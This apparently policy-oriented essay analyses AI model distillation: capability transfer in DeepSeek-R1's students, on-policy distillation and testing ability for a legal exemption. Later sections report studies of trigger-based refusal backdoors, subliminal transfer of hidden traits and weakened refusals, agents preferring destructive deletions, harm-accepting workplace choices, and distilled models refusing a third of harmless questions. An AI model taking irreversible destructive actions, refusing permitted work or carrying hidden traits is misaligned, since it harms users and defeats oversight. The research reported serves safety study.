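The student completed fewer than half as many coding tasks as its teacher, although it would seem a nearly perfect copy to someone who looked only at the web pages.

Some of the improvement came from task rewards rather than the teacher. A comparison model trained on those rewards alone averaged 54.2, higher than any of the five earlier text-only methods that Luo and colleagues tested. The teacher's advice seems to account for most of the remaining gain, because the average fell to 54.6 when they swapped the teacher's replies for replies about other tasks.

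The student's scores also rose on two programming benchmarks outside its training, from 23.1 to 28.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 11.2 to 16.5 on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The 2023 results included no comparable gains on unfamiliar tasks, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the teacher and how much from the task rewards.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) helps explain what carries over from teacher to student. Its method uses the teacher's probabilities, so the results are only indirect evidence about copying from text, but the experiment separates facts from skills cleanly. The facts were random tables of digits that a model could only memorise, and the skill was combining several lookups in the right order. Students of a teacher with the extra skill solved 79% of problems whose structure they had never seen,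 compared with under 1% for a control group. Students of a teacher with extra facts recalled only 13% of those facts.

The same thing happened with real questions. One teacher scored 85% on a set of facts from 2026, but its student scored 10% after training, slightly lower than before. Another teacher, which was good at competition mathematics, raised its student's score from 17% to 24%.

The reason is the direction of the loss. On-policy distillation usually minimises KL(p_S ‖ p_T), which weights every possible word by the student's probability for it. A name the student would almost never write barely counts, so the training can discourage a wrong answer without teaching the right one. When Tang and Yang reversed the direction to KL(p_T ‖ p_S), one student's recall of the new facts rose from 11% to 54%. Plain imitation also uses this second direction, which fits the narrow dataset's success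 in 2023.

### Testing ability instead of resemblance

A law that exempts copies needs a way to recognise them, but checking whether a student gives much the same answers as its teacher would be a poor test of similar ability, even if it is the obvious one. It would have classed the 2023 imitations as similar in ability to ChatGPT, although they knew less than the models they started from. It could also pass a student that is better than its teacher at something the test prompts don't cover, which the exemption is supposed to exclude. And a developer could train a student to pass the test at little cost.

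Similarity is more useful as evidence of where a model came from. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models use software tools, focusing on optional steps. For instance, every agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the booking first. In a controlled experiment, distillation made a student's habits more like its teacher's and less like those of an unrelated model. Such habits may indicate shared training, but they are a bad guide to ability. Among models from companies other than Anthropic, GPT-5 was one of the less similar to the reference model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 was weak. Even long written reasoning can mislead. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found students that matched the typical length of their teacher's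 reasoning but not how that length varied with difficulty.

A better test would measure what the student can get right on tasks with checkable results, such as whether code runs, a proof holds, or a factual claim is true. It would report each ability separately, because averaging the agent tasks above would hide the difference between web pages and coding. It would need experts to judge skills that crowd workers can't, such as laboratory work.

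The test tasks also have to be absent from the imitation data. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), distillation raised a student's accuracy from 49% to 93% on its training questions, but only from 43% to 62% on questions from unseen tasks (with slightly different scoring). The student had learned some judgement but memorised much more. A regulator could write new tasks for each test or require developers to disclose their imitation data.

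Another option is to change familiar questions. *Probing to Refine* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowers distilled models' performance more than their teachers'. A student model may know that 5 − 2 = 3 and still fail the reversed problem, 3 + 2 = 5. The paper also tests models by changing a premise, for example from "all" passengers surviving a crash to "most" surviving, and asking what follows.

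Finally, the regulator should test the student again after cheap extra training in the skill of concern. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 15 on factual questions after broad imitation and 27 after training on just 6,000 relevant examples. Testing only the first version would have badly underestimated what a user could get from the same starting model.

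## DeepSeek-R1's small models: transfer that is growth for the student

The models that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 learned its style but little of its ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used the same basic method, training small models on a larger model's text, and its students far outscored GPT-4o at competition mathematics. The main difference was that DeepSeek's teacher, R1, writes out its intermediate steps before it answers (a reasoning trace), and the students trained on those steps as well as the answers.

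### The teacher and its 800,000 examples

DeepSeek described the work in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a version of which appeared in Nature that September. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded the answers that reached the right result. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

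A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

DeepSeek tested the model on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American high-school competition. The model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although nobody had shown it how to reason. But its answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek used further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to build a second model, R1, which scored 79.8%.

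Partway through those rounds, DeepSeek collected the data it later used to train the students. It had an intermediate version of R1 write several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, many of them from the training data of an earlier model. The final set had 804,745 examples, half of them mathematics and a quarter code. They averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times the largest amount that Gudibande and colleagues used in 2023.

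DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain) on this set for two or three passes. Four were Qwen models from Alibaba and two were Llama models from Meta. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on the students. It expected this would improve them substantially, but left it to other researchers.

DeepSeek removed the wrong answers from this dataset, so a student that reproduced it perfectly would be right more often than the model that wrote it. An exemption that excluded all distillation from checked answers would therefore not cover these students, even though none of them was better than R1.

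### Scores by size

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher, 671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
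| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32B Qwen student scored 91% as high as R1 on AIME with about a twentieth of the parameters. Its score was even closer to that of the intermediate version of R1 that generated the reasoning traces, which scored 74.0% at the end of its training stage. The Qwen student also beat the 70B Llama student on AIME, despite being less than half its size.

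Whether DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beats GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends on the test. It beat both in mathematics and on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, where its rating was 954 against 759 for GPT-4o and 717 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On LiveCodeBench it did only about half as well as GPT-4o. On GPQA, where guessing among four options scores 25%, it was 9 points above chance, while R1 was 46 points above. DeepSeek calls it remarkable that a model this small outperforms the best closed models, but its comparison leaves out OpenAI's o1, a closed reasoning model that scored 79.2% on AIME.

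The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found a larger loss on a test that DeepSeek did not run on its students: AIME problems in 55 languages. The 70B student scored 29.3, against 73.5 for R1. Its smaller size can't explain the gap, because Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that is smaller still, scored 68.0. DeepSeek's mathematics examples were mostly in Chinese and English, and the student seems to have learned to reason well mainly in those languages.

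Distillation that improves a student in one ability, such as mathematics, can damage its other abilities. In *ReAD*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled a 70B Llama model into an 8B one, targeting one of eight abilities at a time. The targeted ability improved more between 20 million and 80 million training tokens than between 80 million and 150 million, while the average harm to the other abilities kept growing.

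### Could the student have learned this alone?

DeepSeek tested this by training the same 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning and no teacher. The training ran for more than 10,000 steps with 512 answers per step, so the model made over five million attempts at problems.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
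| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The advantage formula helps to explain the difference. If all 16 of a model's answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question. This happens to a weak model on most hard problems. R1's traces give the weak model worked solutions to the same kind of problem. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve.

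The student's training was cheap because DeepSeek had already paid for the teacher. The company estimates that R1's reinforcement learning and preparing its data took 147,000 processor-hours, or about $294,000 at rental prices, on top of what it had spent on the base model.

Models of this size can also score higher than the 47%. Four months later, the Qwen team trained Qwen3-32B, which reached 83.8% on AIME 2024 after its own reinforcement learning, above R1. It had a newer base model, and before the reinforcement learning it had gone through a little distillation, training on a small selection of answers, many of them written by QwQ-32B. DeepSeek's comparison is good evidence that a small model can learn to reason with far less compute when it has a teacher, but it doesn't prove that a teacher is necessary.

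### Sharper answers or new ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that distillation gives a model solutions it lacked, while reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable at producing solutions it already had.

Their evidence depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

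1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90% on A but lowers it to zero on B. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. Anyone who wants a single answer will prefer the trained model, although it can no longer solve one of the two problems.

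Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. After they excluded one ambiguous case, six problems remained, and the model had reasoned correctly at least once on five of them.

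By contrast, R1's 7B student had a pass@k well above its base model's, however many attempts the models were given. It could solve problems that the base model had failed on every time.

Other researchers have disputed the claim about reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the right choice and order of training problems can take a model beyond its base. It also cites studies in which longer, carefully controlled training had the same result, and others in which researchers found real improvement when they judged the reasoning as well as the final answer. Yue and colleagues themselves left open whether a model given more training would overtake its base.

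*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) objects that the comparison is "apples-to-oranges". Reinforcement learning works with what the model already has, while distillation brings in a second model, and R1's 800,000 responses probably contained a good deal of new knowledge as well as a style of reasoning. This objection is fair, but it doesn't weaken the case for an exemption, because if the student's new solutions came from the teacher, they already existed.

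The dispute shows that a regulator should be careful with pass@k. With a large enough k, reinforcement learning can appear to create no new ability, and a law that measured growth this way might exempt the training that took DeepSeek's model from 15.6% to 77.9%. A correct answer that turns up once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it, which is easy when a program can check the answer but usually hard otherwise.

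### On-policy distillation

DeepSeek's students learned from finished text, so like all models trained this way, they had little practice continuing from their own mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, recount an older result that, in the worst case, the total error from small copying mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the length of an answer can therefore quadruple the total error, and reasoning traces run to thousands of tokens.

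On-policy distillation avoids this problem. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes, for every token, the probability that it would have given to the student's choice at that point.
3. Each token gets the score r = log(p_T / p_S), where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for it.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
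5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Suppose the student adds two numbers where it should have multiplied them. The student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gave it 0.05. The score is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so the student becomes less likely to add there. A reward for the final answer would have indicated only that something in several pages of work was wrong.

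A negative score doesn't show which token would have been better. The student also needs the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives, which many developers use when they have them. The teacher's feedback can also get worse as the student strays. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which a teacher continued a student's mathematical reasoning less accurately the longer the student's part was.

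The Qwen team made six of its smaller Qwen3 models this way. It first trained them on the teachers' written answers and then used on-policy distillation, with Qwen3-32B or a 235B model as the teacher. To measure the saving, the team took an 8B student after the first phase and trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation.

| 8B student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | LiveCodeBench | Processor-hours |
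|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first phase | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.0 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results for a tenth of the computation, but again only because the teacher already existed. The Qwen team also points to the rise in pass@64 as a sign that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. That agrees with Yue and colleagues, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 90.0 to 93.3 is one extra problem. The rise on the 2025 competition was also one problem.

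On-policy distillation doesn't always work so well. In *SEAD*, Lee, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a 7B student that averaged 58.2 on six mathematics tests and a 32B teacher that averaged 75.4. Plain on-policy distillation raised the student to 59.2, closing about 6% of the gap. They attribute the small gain to wasted corrections. Both models already predicted about half of the tokens with high confidence, and on problems far beyond the student, its attempts were so incoherent that the teacher's scores were mostly noise. Starting with easier problems, skipping the high-confidence tokens and adjusting the loss during training raised the student to 64.0, closing about a third of the gap.

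### Where compression ends

In all of these cases a larger model teaches a smaller one. Distillation doesn't require the teacher to be larger, and developers have begun to use it for other purposes.

One of these is to aim past the teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the student before training, and exaggerates the difference. For a single choice among possible answers y, the target is

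target(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · (p_T(y) / p_ref(y))^λ.

At λ = 1 this is the teacher's probability. Suppose a proof has two possible next steps, and the reference model gives the first a probability of 0.2 while the teacher gives it 0.4. At λ = 2 the target is 0.64, so the student is trained to favour that step more strongly than the teacher does. According to Song and Zheng, this can help in mathematics and code, but too large a λ makes answers longer and worse. The argument for an exemption relied on the training objective being lowest when the student matched the teacher, which is no longer true when λ is above 1.

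*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the difference between a weaker and a stronger 4B model and adds it to the predictions of an 8B model to make the target for an 8B student. Both 4B models can be weaker than the student. A laboratory could in principle train a small model by reinforcement learning, where experiments take less compute, and then transfer the improvement to a large one. An AI would then be helping to build a stronger AI, which the proposed bans are meant to prevent, but the method would still be distillation.

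The most widespread use is merging. A developer trains several copies of a model by reinforcement learning, each in a different field, then distils them into one student. The teacher for each prompt's field scores the student's answer, so a mathematics specialist scores its mathematics. *P²-MOPD* (2026) lists recent technical reports from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Kimi that use this method.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such merger in detail. The developers trained twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each. Three covered mathematics, science and code; five covered software tools and agent work; and four covered matters such as following instructions, safety and when not to answer. The twelve were too large to fit in the processors' memory together, so the system loaded each one when a prompt required it. The result was one model that is the same size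 as each teacher and cheaper to run than all twelve.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that its merged student matched or exceeded the strongest teacher in most fields. Part of the gain may come from the training formula's added reward for task outcomes. But even if the student only equaled each specialist teacher in that teacher's field, this would be capability growth under the definitions used so far, provided no earlier model was that good at both mathematics and code. The student could then do tasks that need both, which none of its teachers could.

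A drafter could try to exclude these cases by limiting the exemption to a single teacher and a smaller student. Song and Zheng provide some support for this limit. With one method they report on, students outscored their teachers when they were the same size or had several teachers, but the student that was smaller than its teacher scored below it. However, Lu and Liu's small student would still qualify, even though it beat a larger, poorly trained teacher.

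Excluding merged students from the exemption might also achieve less than it seems to, because developers can combine specialists without distillation by averaging their parameters. No model produces training data for another when parameters are averaged, so a ban on training AI with AI outputs would not cover it. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports that averaging closed 67% of the gap between a base model and specialists that worked with images as well as text. Another study it cites found that averaging text specialists closed less than half of the gap.

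### What the R1 students changed

DeepSeek's six students are on the safer side of all these lines. Each had one teacher, was much smaller than that teacher, and scored below it on every test DeepSeek reported. R1 itself had only matched o1 on AIME. Releasing the students did not raise the best score that any model could achieve.

The students improved substantially. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47% after training on millions of its own attempts and 73% after distillation from R1. Because the students are open-weight, anyone could download them and get that ability, and the smaller ones run on a good home computer. ControlAI's UK bill would count a gain of this kind in hacking as a material improvement, though a measure that covers only frontier models would show no change.

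Other developers soon built on the students. One group took the 14B student, applied the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had left out, and produced DeepCoder-14B. Yue and colleagues described it in 2025 as the most powerful open coding model trained in this way. An exemption for distillation would have covered DeepSeek's part of that work but not the second group's, even though the second group's starting model reasoned well only because DeepSeek had distilled it.

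## What a student keeps of its teacher's safeguards and hidden traits

DeepSeek's students learned to reason from R1. A company that offers a model to the public usually restricts it by training it to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and deciding who gets an account. If a student has its teacher's ability without these safeguards, then distillation has added something, because the same ability now comes with fewer restrictions.

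In *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, Wei and Shu (2026) claim that a student usually keeps more of its teacher's abilities than of its safeguards, because "capability is more portable than control". They worry about a student that can do nearly everything its teacher can but differs greatly in the properties that keep a model governable, such as consistent refusals. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Anthropic makes a similar claim about illicit copies of its own models.

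A downloaded student doesn't include the developer's filters, logging or account rules, because these run on the developer's servers, outside the model's parameters. These safeguards can matter a lot. *DeepSeek-R1* rates the model's own safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and calls it superior only when combined with a separate risk control system. It is an open question what happens to the safeguards in the parameters, which are mainly trained refusals.

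### Safety tests of the R1 students

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested DeepSeek's 70B student, its teacher, and Llama 3.3, the model the student started from. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini as an example of a closed reasoning model. The figures are the percentage of safe responses to unsafe prompts.

| Test | Llama 3.3 (starting model) | 70B student | R1 (teacher) | o3-mini |
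|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The student was less safe than its starting model, Llama, on all four tests. It was less safe than its teacher, R1, on two tests, equally safe on one and safer on one. R1 had few safeguards to pass on, so the safeguards the student lost were mostly Llama's. This makes R1 a poor test of whether a student keeps a well-protected teacher's refusals.

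The student's unsafe responses were also more competent than Llama 3.3's. An automatic grader gave its phishing attempts 1.96 for social-engineering skill on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3 and 2.89 for R1.

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six students in Chinese. They found that four had become worse at recognising risky content and two had become better. The 14B student fell furthest, from 91.6% to 81.9%, while the 8B Llama student rose from 69.2% to 76.5%. The team suggests that the two improved students started with weak Chinese or weak safety training and improved somewhat at both by training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. On a second test, which used questions that a model should refuse, four of the six students gave harmful answers less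 often than before.

Some of the apparent loss is probably an artefact of the comparison. DeepSeek built its 32B student from the plain Qwen2.5-32B, but the team compared it with the version that Alibaba had trained further to follow instructions. The student started without that version's safety training, so it couldn't have lost it in distillation. The 70B student did start from an instruction-trained model, and its score for recognising risky content fell from 87.4% to 82.6%.

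*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained ones, all between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The comparison covered more than refusals.

| Measure | Instruction-trained models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
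| Harmless moral questions refused | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Personal data disclosed after examples encouraging it | 96.5% | 49.7% |

The distilled models protected personal data much better but stereotyped people more. They also refused nearly a third of harmless moral questions, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove a model is safe. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning had a toxicity score of 31.4%, so the alternative to distillation wasn't safer on that measure.

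### What the training text leaves out

A refusal appears only when someone makes a harmful request. If the text a teacher generates to train its student consists of mathematics and code, it may contain no refusals.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a particular trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The most effective trigger, a combination of common words, made the teachers refuse at least 99% of the time. The researchers then distilled each teacher using ordinary instructions. Students trained on the teacher's written answers refused 0% to 3% of triggered requests, while students trained on its probabilities (soft targets) for the same instructions refused 19% to 85.5%. The written answers contained no refusals, but the probabilities evidently reflected the teacher's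 tendency to refuse.

Abilities passed to the student in both forms. A student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 50.0% on a school science test. It scored 57.3% after training on the everyday answers of a teacher that had studied for such tests, and 49.2% after training on those of a teacher that had not. This suggests a plausible mechanism for Wei and Shu's claim, at least for copying from text. A teacher's general knowledge slightly changes everything it writes, while a refusal changes only its answers to certain requests.

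Students can also lose refusals they already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made models from several families more useful but more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Adding refusals to the training text doesn't always solve the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students became less safe after training on safe refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, even though jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. The paper suggests that distillation may have magnified the teacher's few failures. Because o1-mini was well protected, this result is better evidence for Wei and Shu than anything about R1.

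### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
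2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat", far more often than before. The effect appears mainly when teacher and student share a starting model, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose both models start with parameters θ₀ and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ, so that its parameters are θ₀ + Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. The outputs of the two models then differ by about JΔ. If the training minimises the squared difference, the student's first step is

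η · Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about, unless the change has no effect on them at all.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates this. Both start at 0. The numbers the model writes depend on a + b, and its fondness for cats depends only on b. The teacher has a = 0 and b = 1. Matching the teacher's numbers requires only that a + b equal 1, so training raises both of the student's parameters equally, to 0.5 each. The student now writes the same numbers as the teacher and has half its fondness for cats. In a model from another family, the parameters that determine the numbers may not affect its fondness for cats.

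The theorem covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may stop following the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

The effect is fragile. Most experiments train a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the trait failed to transfer when the adapter was too small or too large, and when they trained all of the student's parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) confirms on three models that transfer fails when all parameters are trained. The effect also depends on the opening instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in 1% when the instructions gave it a different name.

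Love of wolves is harmless, but weak safeguards can spread in a similar way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's refusals to various degrees and had it answer harmless prompts. They trained a copy of the original model on these answers, then gave both models 100 harmful requests. Their transfer ratio is

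τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

where each rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, and the control student learned from the original teacher. A ratio of 0 means that none of the damage passed on and 1 means that all of it did.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama-2: teacher | Llama-2: student | τ | Qwen2.5: teacher | Qwen2.5: student | τ |
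|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Llama student kept nearly all of its refusals until the teacher had lost almost all of its own, while the Qwen student got worse at every stage. König and colleagues used adapters throughout, so the ratios might be much lower for a developer who trains the whole student.

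### Unsafe habits in ordinary training data

In practice, student models learn from much richer material than numbers. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts when a milder action would do. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports. The researchers removed every plan that mentioned deletion in any form and trained students on the rest.

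When a task left the choice open, a student that shared the teacher's starting model chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of that increase came from the terse style of the plans, since the rate also rose, to 6.9%, in a control student whose teacher preferred reversible actions. In a simulation that carried out the actions, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control. A second AI model checked the 1,200 filtered plans and removed one, which didn't reduce the effect. The students mostly obeyed when a task explicitly ruled out deletion.

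The 35.5% is an average across three students made with the same recipe, whose individual rates were 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. A regulator who tested only the first would have greatly underestimated the rates of the other two.

Dang and colleagues found some transfer from Llama to Qwen, though one of three runs showed the opposite effect. Tang and Yen (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Imprinting*. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one that tended to accept risks to people to reach its goals and one that tended to avoid them. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They trained three smaller models on these answers, two of them from other model families, then asked these students to make workplace decisions in which meeting a target might injure someone.

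| Student | Avoided harm after learning from the harm-accepting teacher | Avoided harm after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The other teacher would have chosen differently for about 2% of the tokens in the answers. Leaving those tokens out of the training closed 59% of the gap for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5. In the same experiment with teachers built from a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and almost absent for Granite.

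A shared starting model therefore seems important for training on number lists but unnecessary for training on long written answers, which presumably carry much more information about the teacher. Tang and Yen's results also conflict with Wei and Shu's, because students of the cautious Qwen teacher became more cautious after training. This kind of caution affects ordinary answers, so students can learn it from them, but they can't learn a rarely used refusal that way.

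### Removing an ability before distillation

A developer can also try to remove a dangerous ability from the teacher itself, which is called unlearning. The usual methods suppress the ability without erasing it, and a little further training brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distillation can make the removal last longer. They proceeded as follows:

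1. They took a trained model and applied a standard unlearning method to it.
2. They created a student of the same design with random parameters.
3. They trained the student to match the suppressed model's soft targets on general text.
4. They retrained both models on the unwanted subject and compared how fast the ability returned.

In one experiment, the goal was to remove Korean from a model that had learned English and Korean in equal amounts. In another, it was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The students relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never encountered it.

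The random start is essential. Lee and colleagues also trained the original bilingual model until its outputs closely matched those of a model that had never seen Korean, but it relearned Korean much faster than the other model learned it, because its parameters still encoded the language. This fits the theory of subliminal learning, in which a teacher's hidden traits pass to a student through unrelated outputs when the two share a starting point.

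Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers devised a compromise that starts from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the teacher to discard. A higher α makes the removal more durable, but the repair then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. People also had to label only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to check all of it.

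These models were tiny, with about 100 million parameters in the Korean experiment. The method again slowed relearning on a more realistic task, removing knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from a model with 2 billion parameters. However, the model's general-knowledge score fell by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training data.

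Commercial student models rarely start from random parameters. DistilBERT began with half of BERT's layers, and DeepSeek's students began as Qwen and Llama models. If the starting model already has a dangerous ability, distilling from a teacher that lacks it offers little protection.

### Should an exemption require safety tests?

Distillation passes on a teacher's abilities more readily than its safeguards when those safeguards sit outside the model's parameters, and often when they consist of refusals that don't appear in the training text. This is not a general rule, because a cautious teacher can make its students more cautious, and a student trained from scratch on the outputs of a teacher that has unlearned an ability is harder to misuse than the teacher. The result depends on choices that vary between developers, including whether anyone trains the student for safety afterwards. When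 Zhang and colleagues retrained the whole R1 family on about 50,000 examples of safe behaviour and reasoning, the share of risky questions the models refused rose by 18 percentage points, with no significant loss of reasoning ability.

Neither the teacher's test results nor the training data reliably predict how safe a student will be, so an exemption could reasonably require fresh tests of each student. Dang and colleagues argue for behavioural tests of both teacher and student, and all their experiments, including the training, took only about 24 hours on a single processor. Expert tests of dangerous skills would cost far more.

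Two standard refusal benchmarks showed no consistent difference between the students of Tang and Yen's two teachers, but the workplace decisions showed a clear one. A regulator would therefore need to test models in situations where they have to choose for themselves, as well as with openly harmful requests. Even these tests could miss a behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger.

The law would also have to specify what a student's safety is compared against. DeepSeek's 70B student would fail all four of Zhou and colleagues' tests if it had to be as safe as Llama 3.3, but only two if it had to be as safe as R1. The exemption rests on the idea that the student adds nothing to what already exists, which suggests comparing it with the teacher as the public uses it, including any filters and monitoring. Few downloadable students of a well-guarded commercial model would meet that standard.

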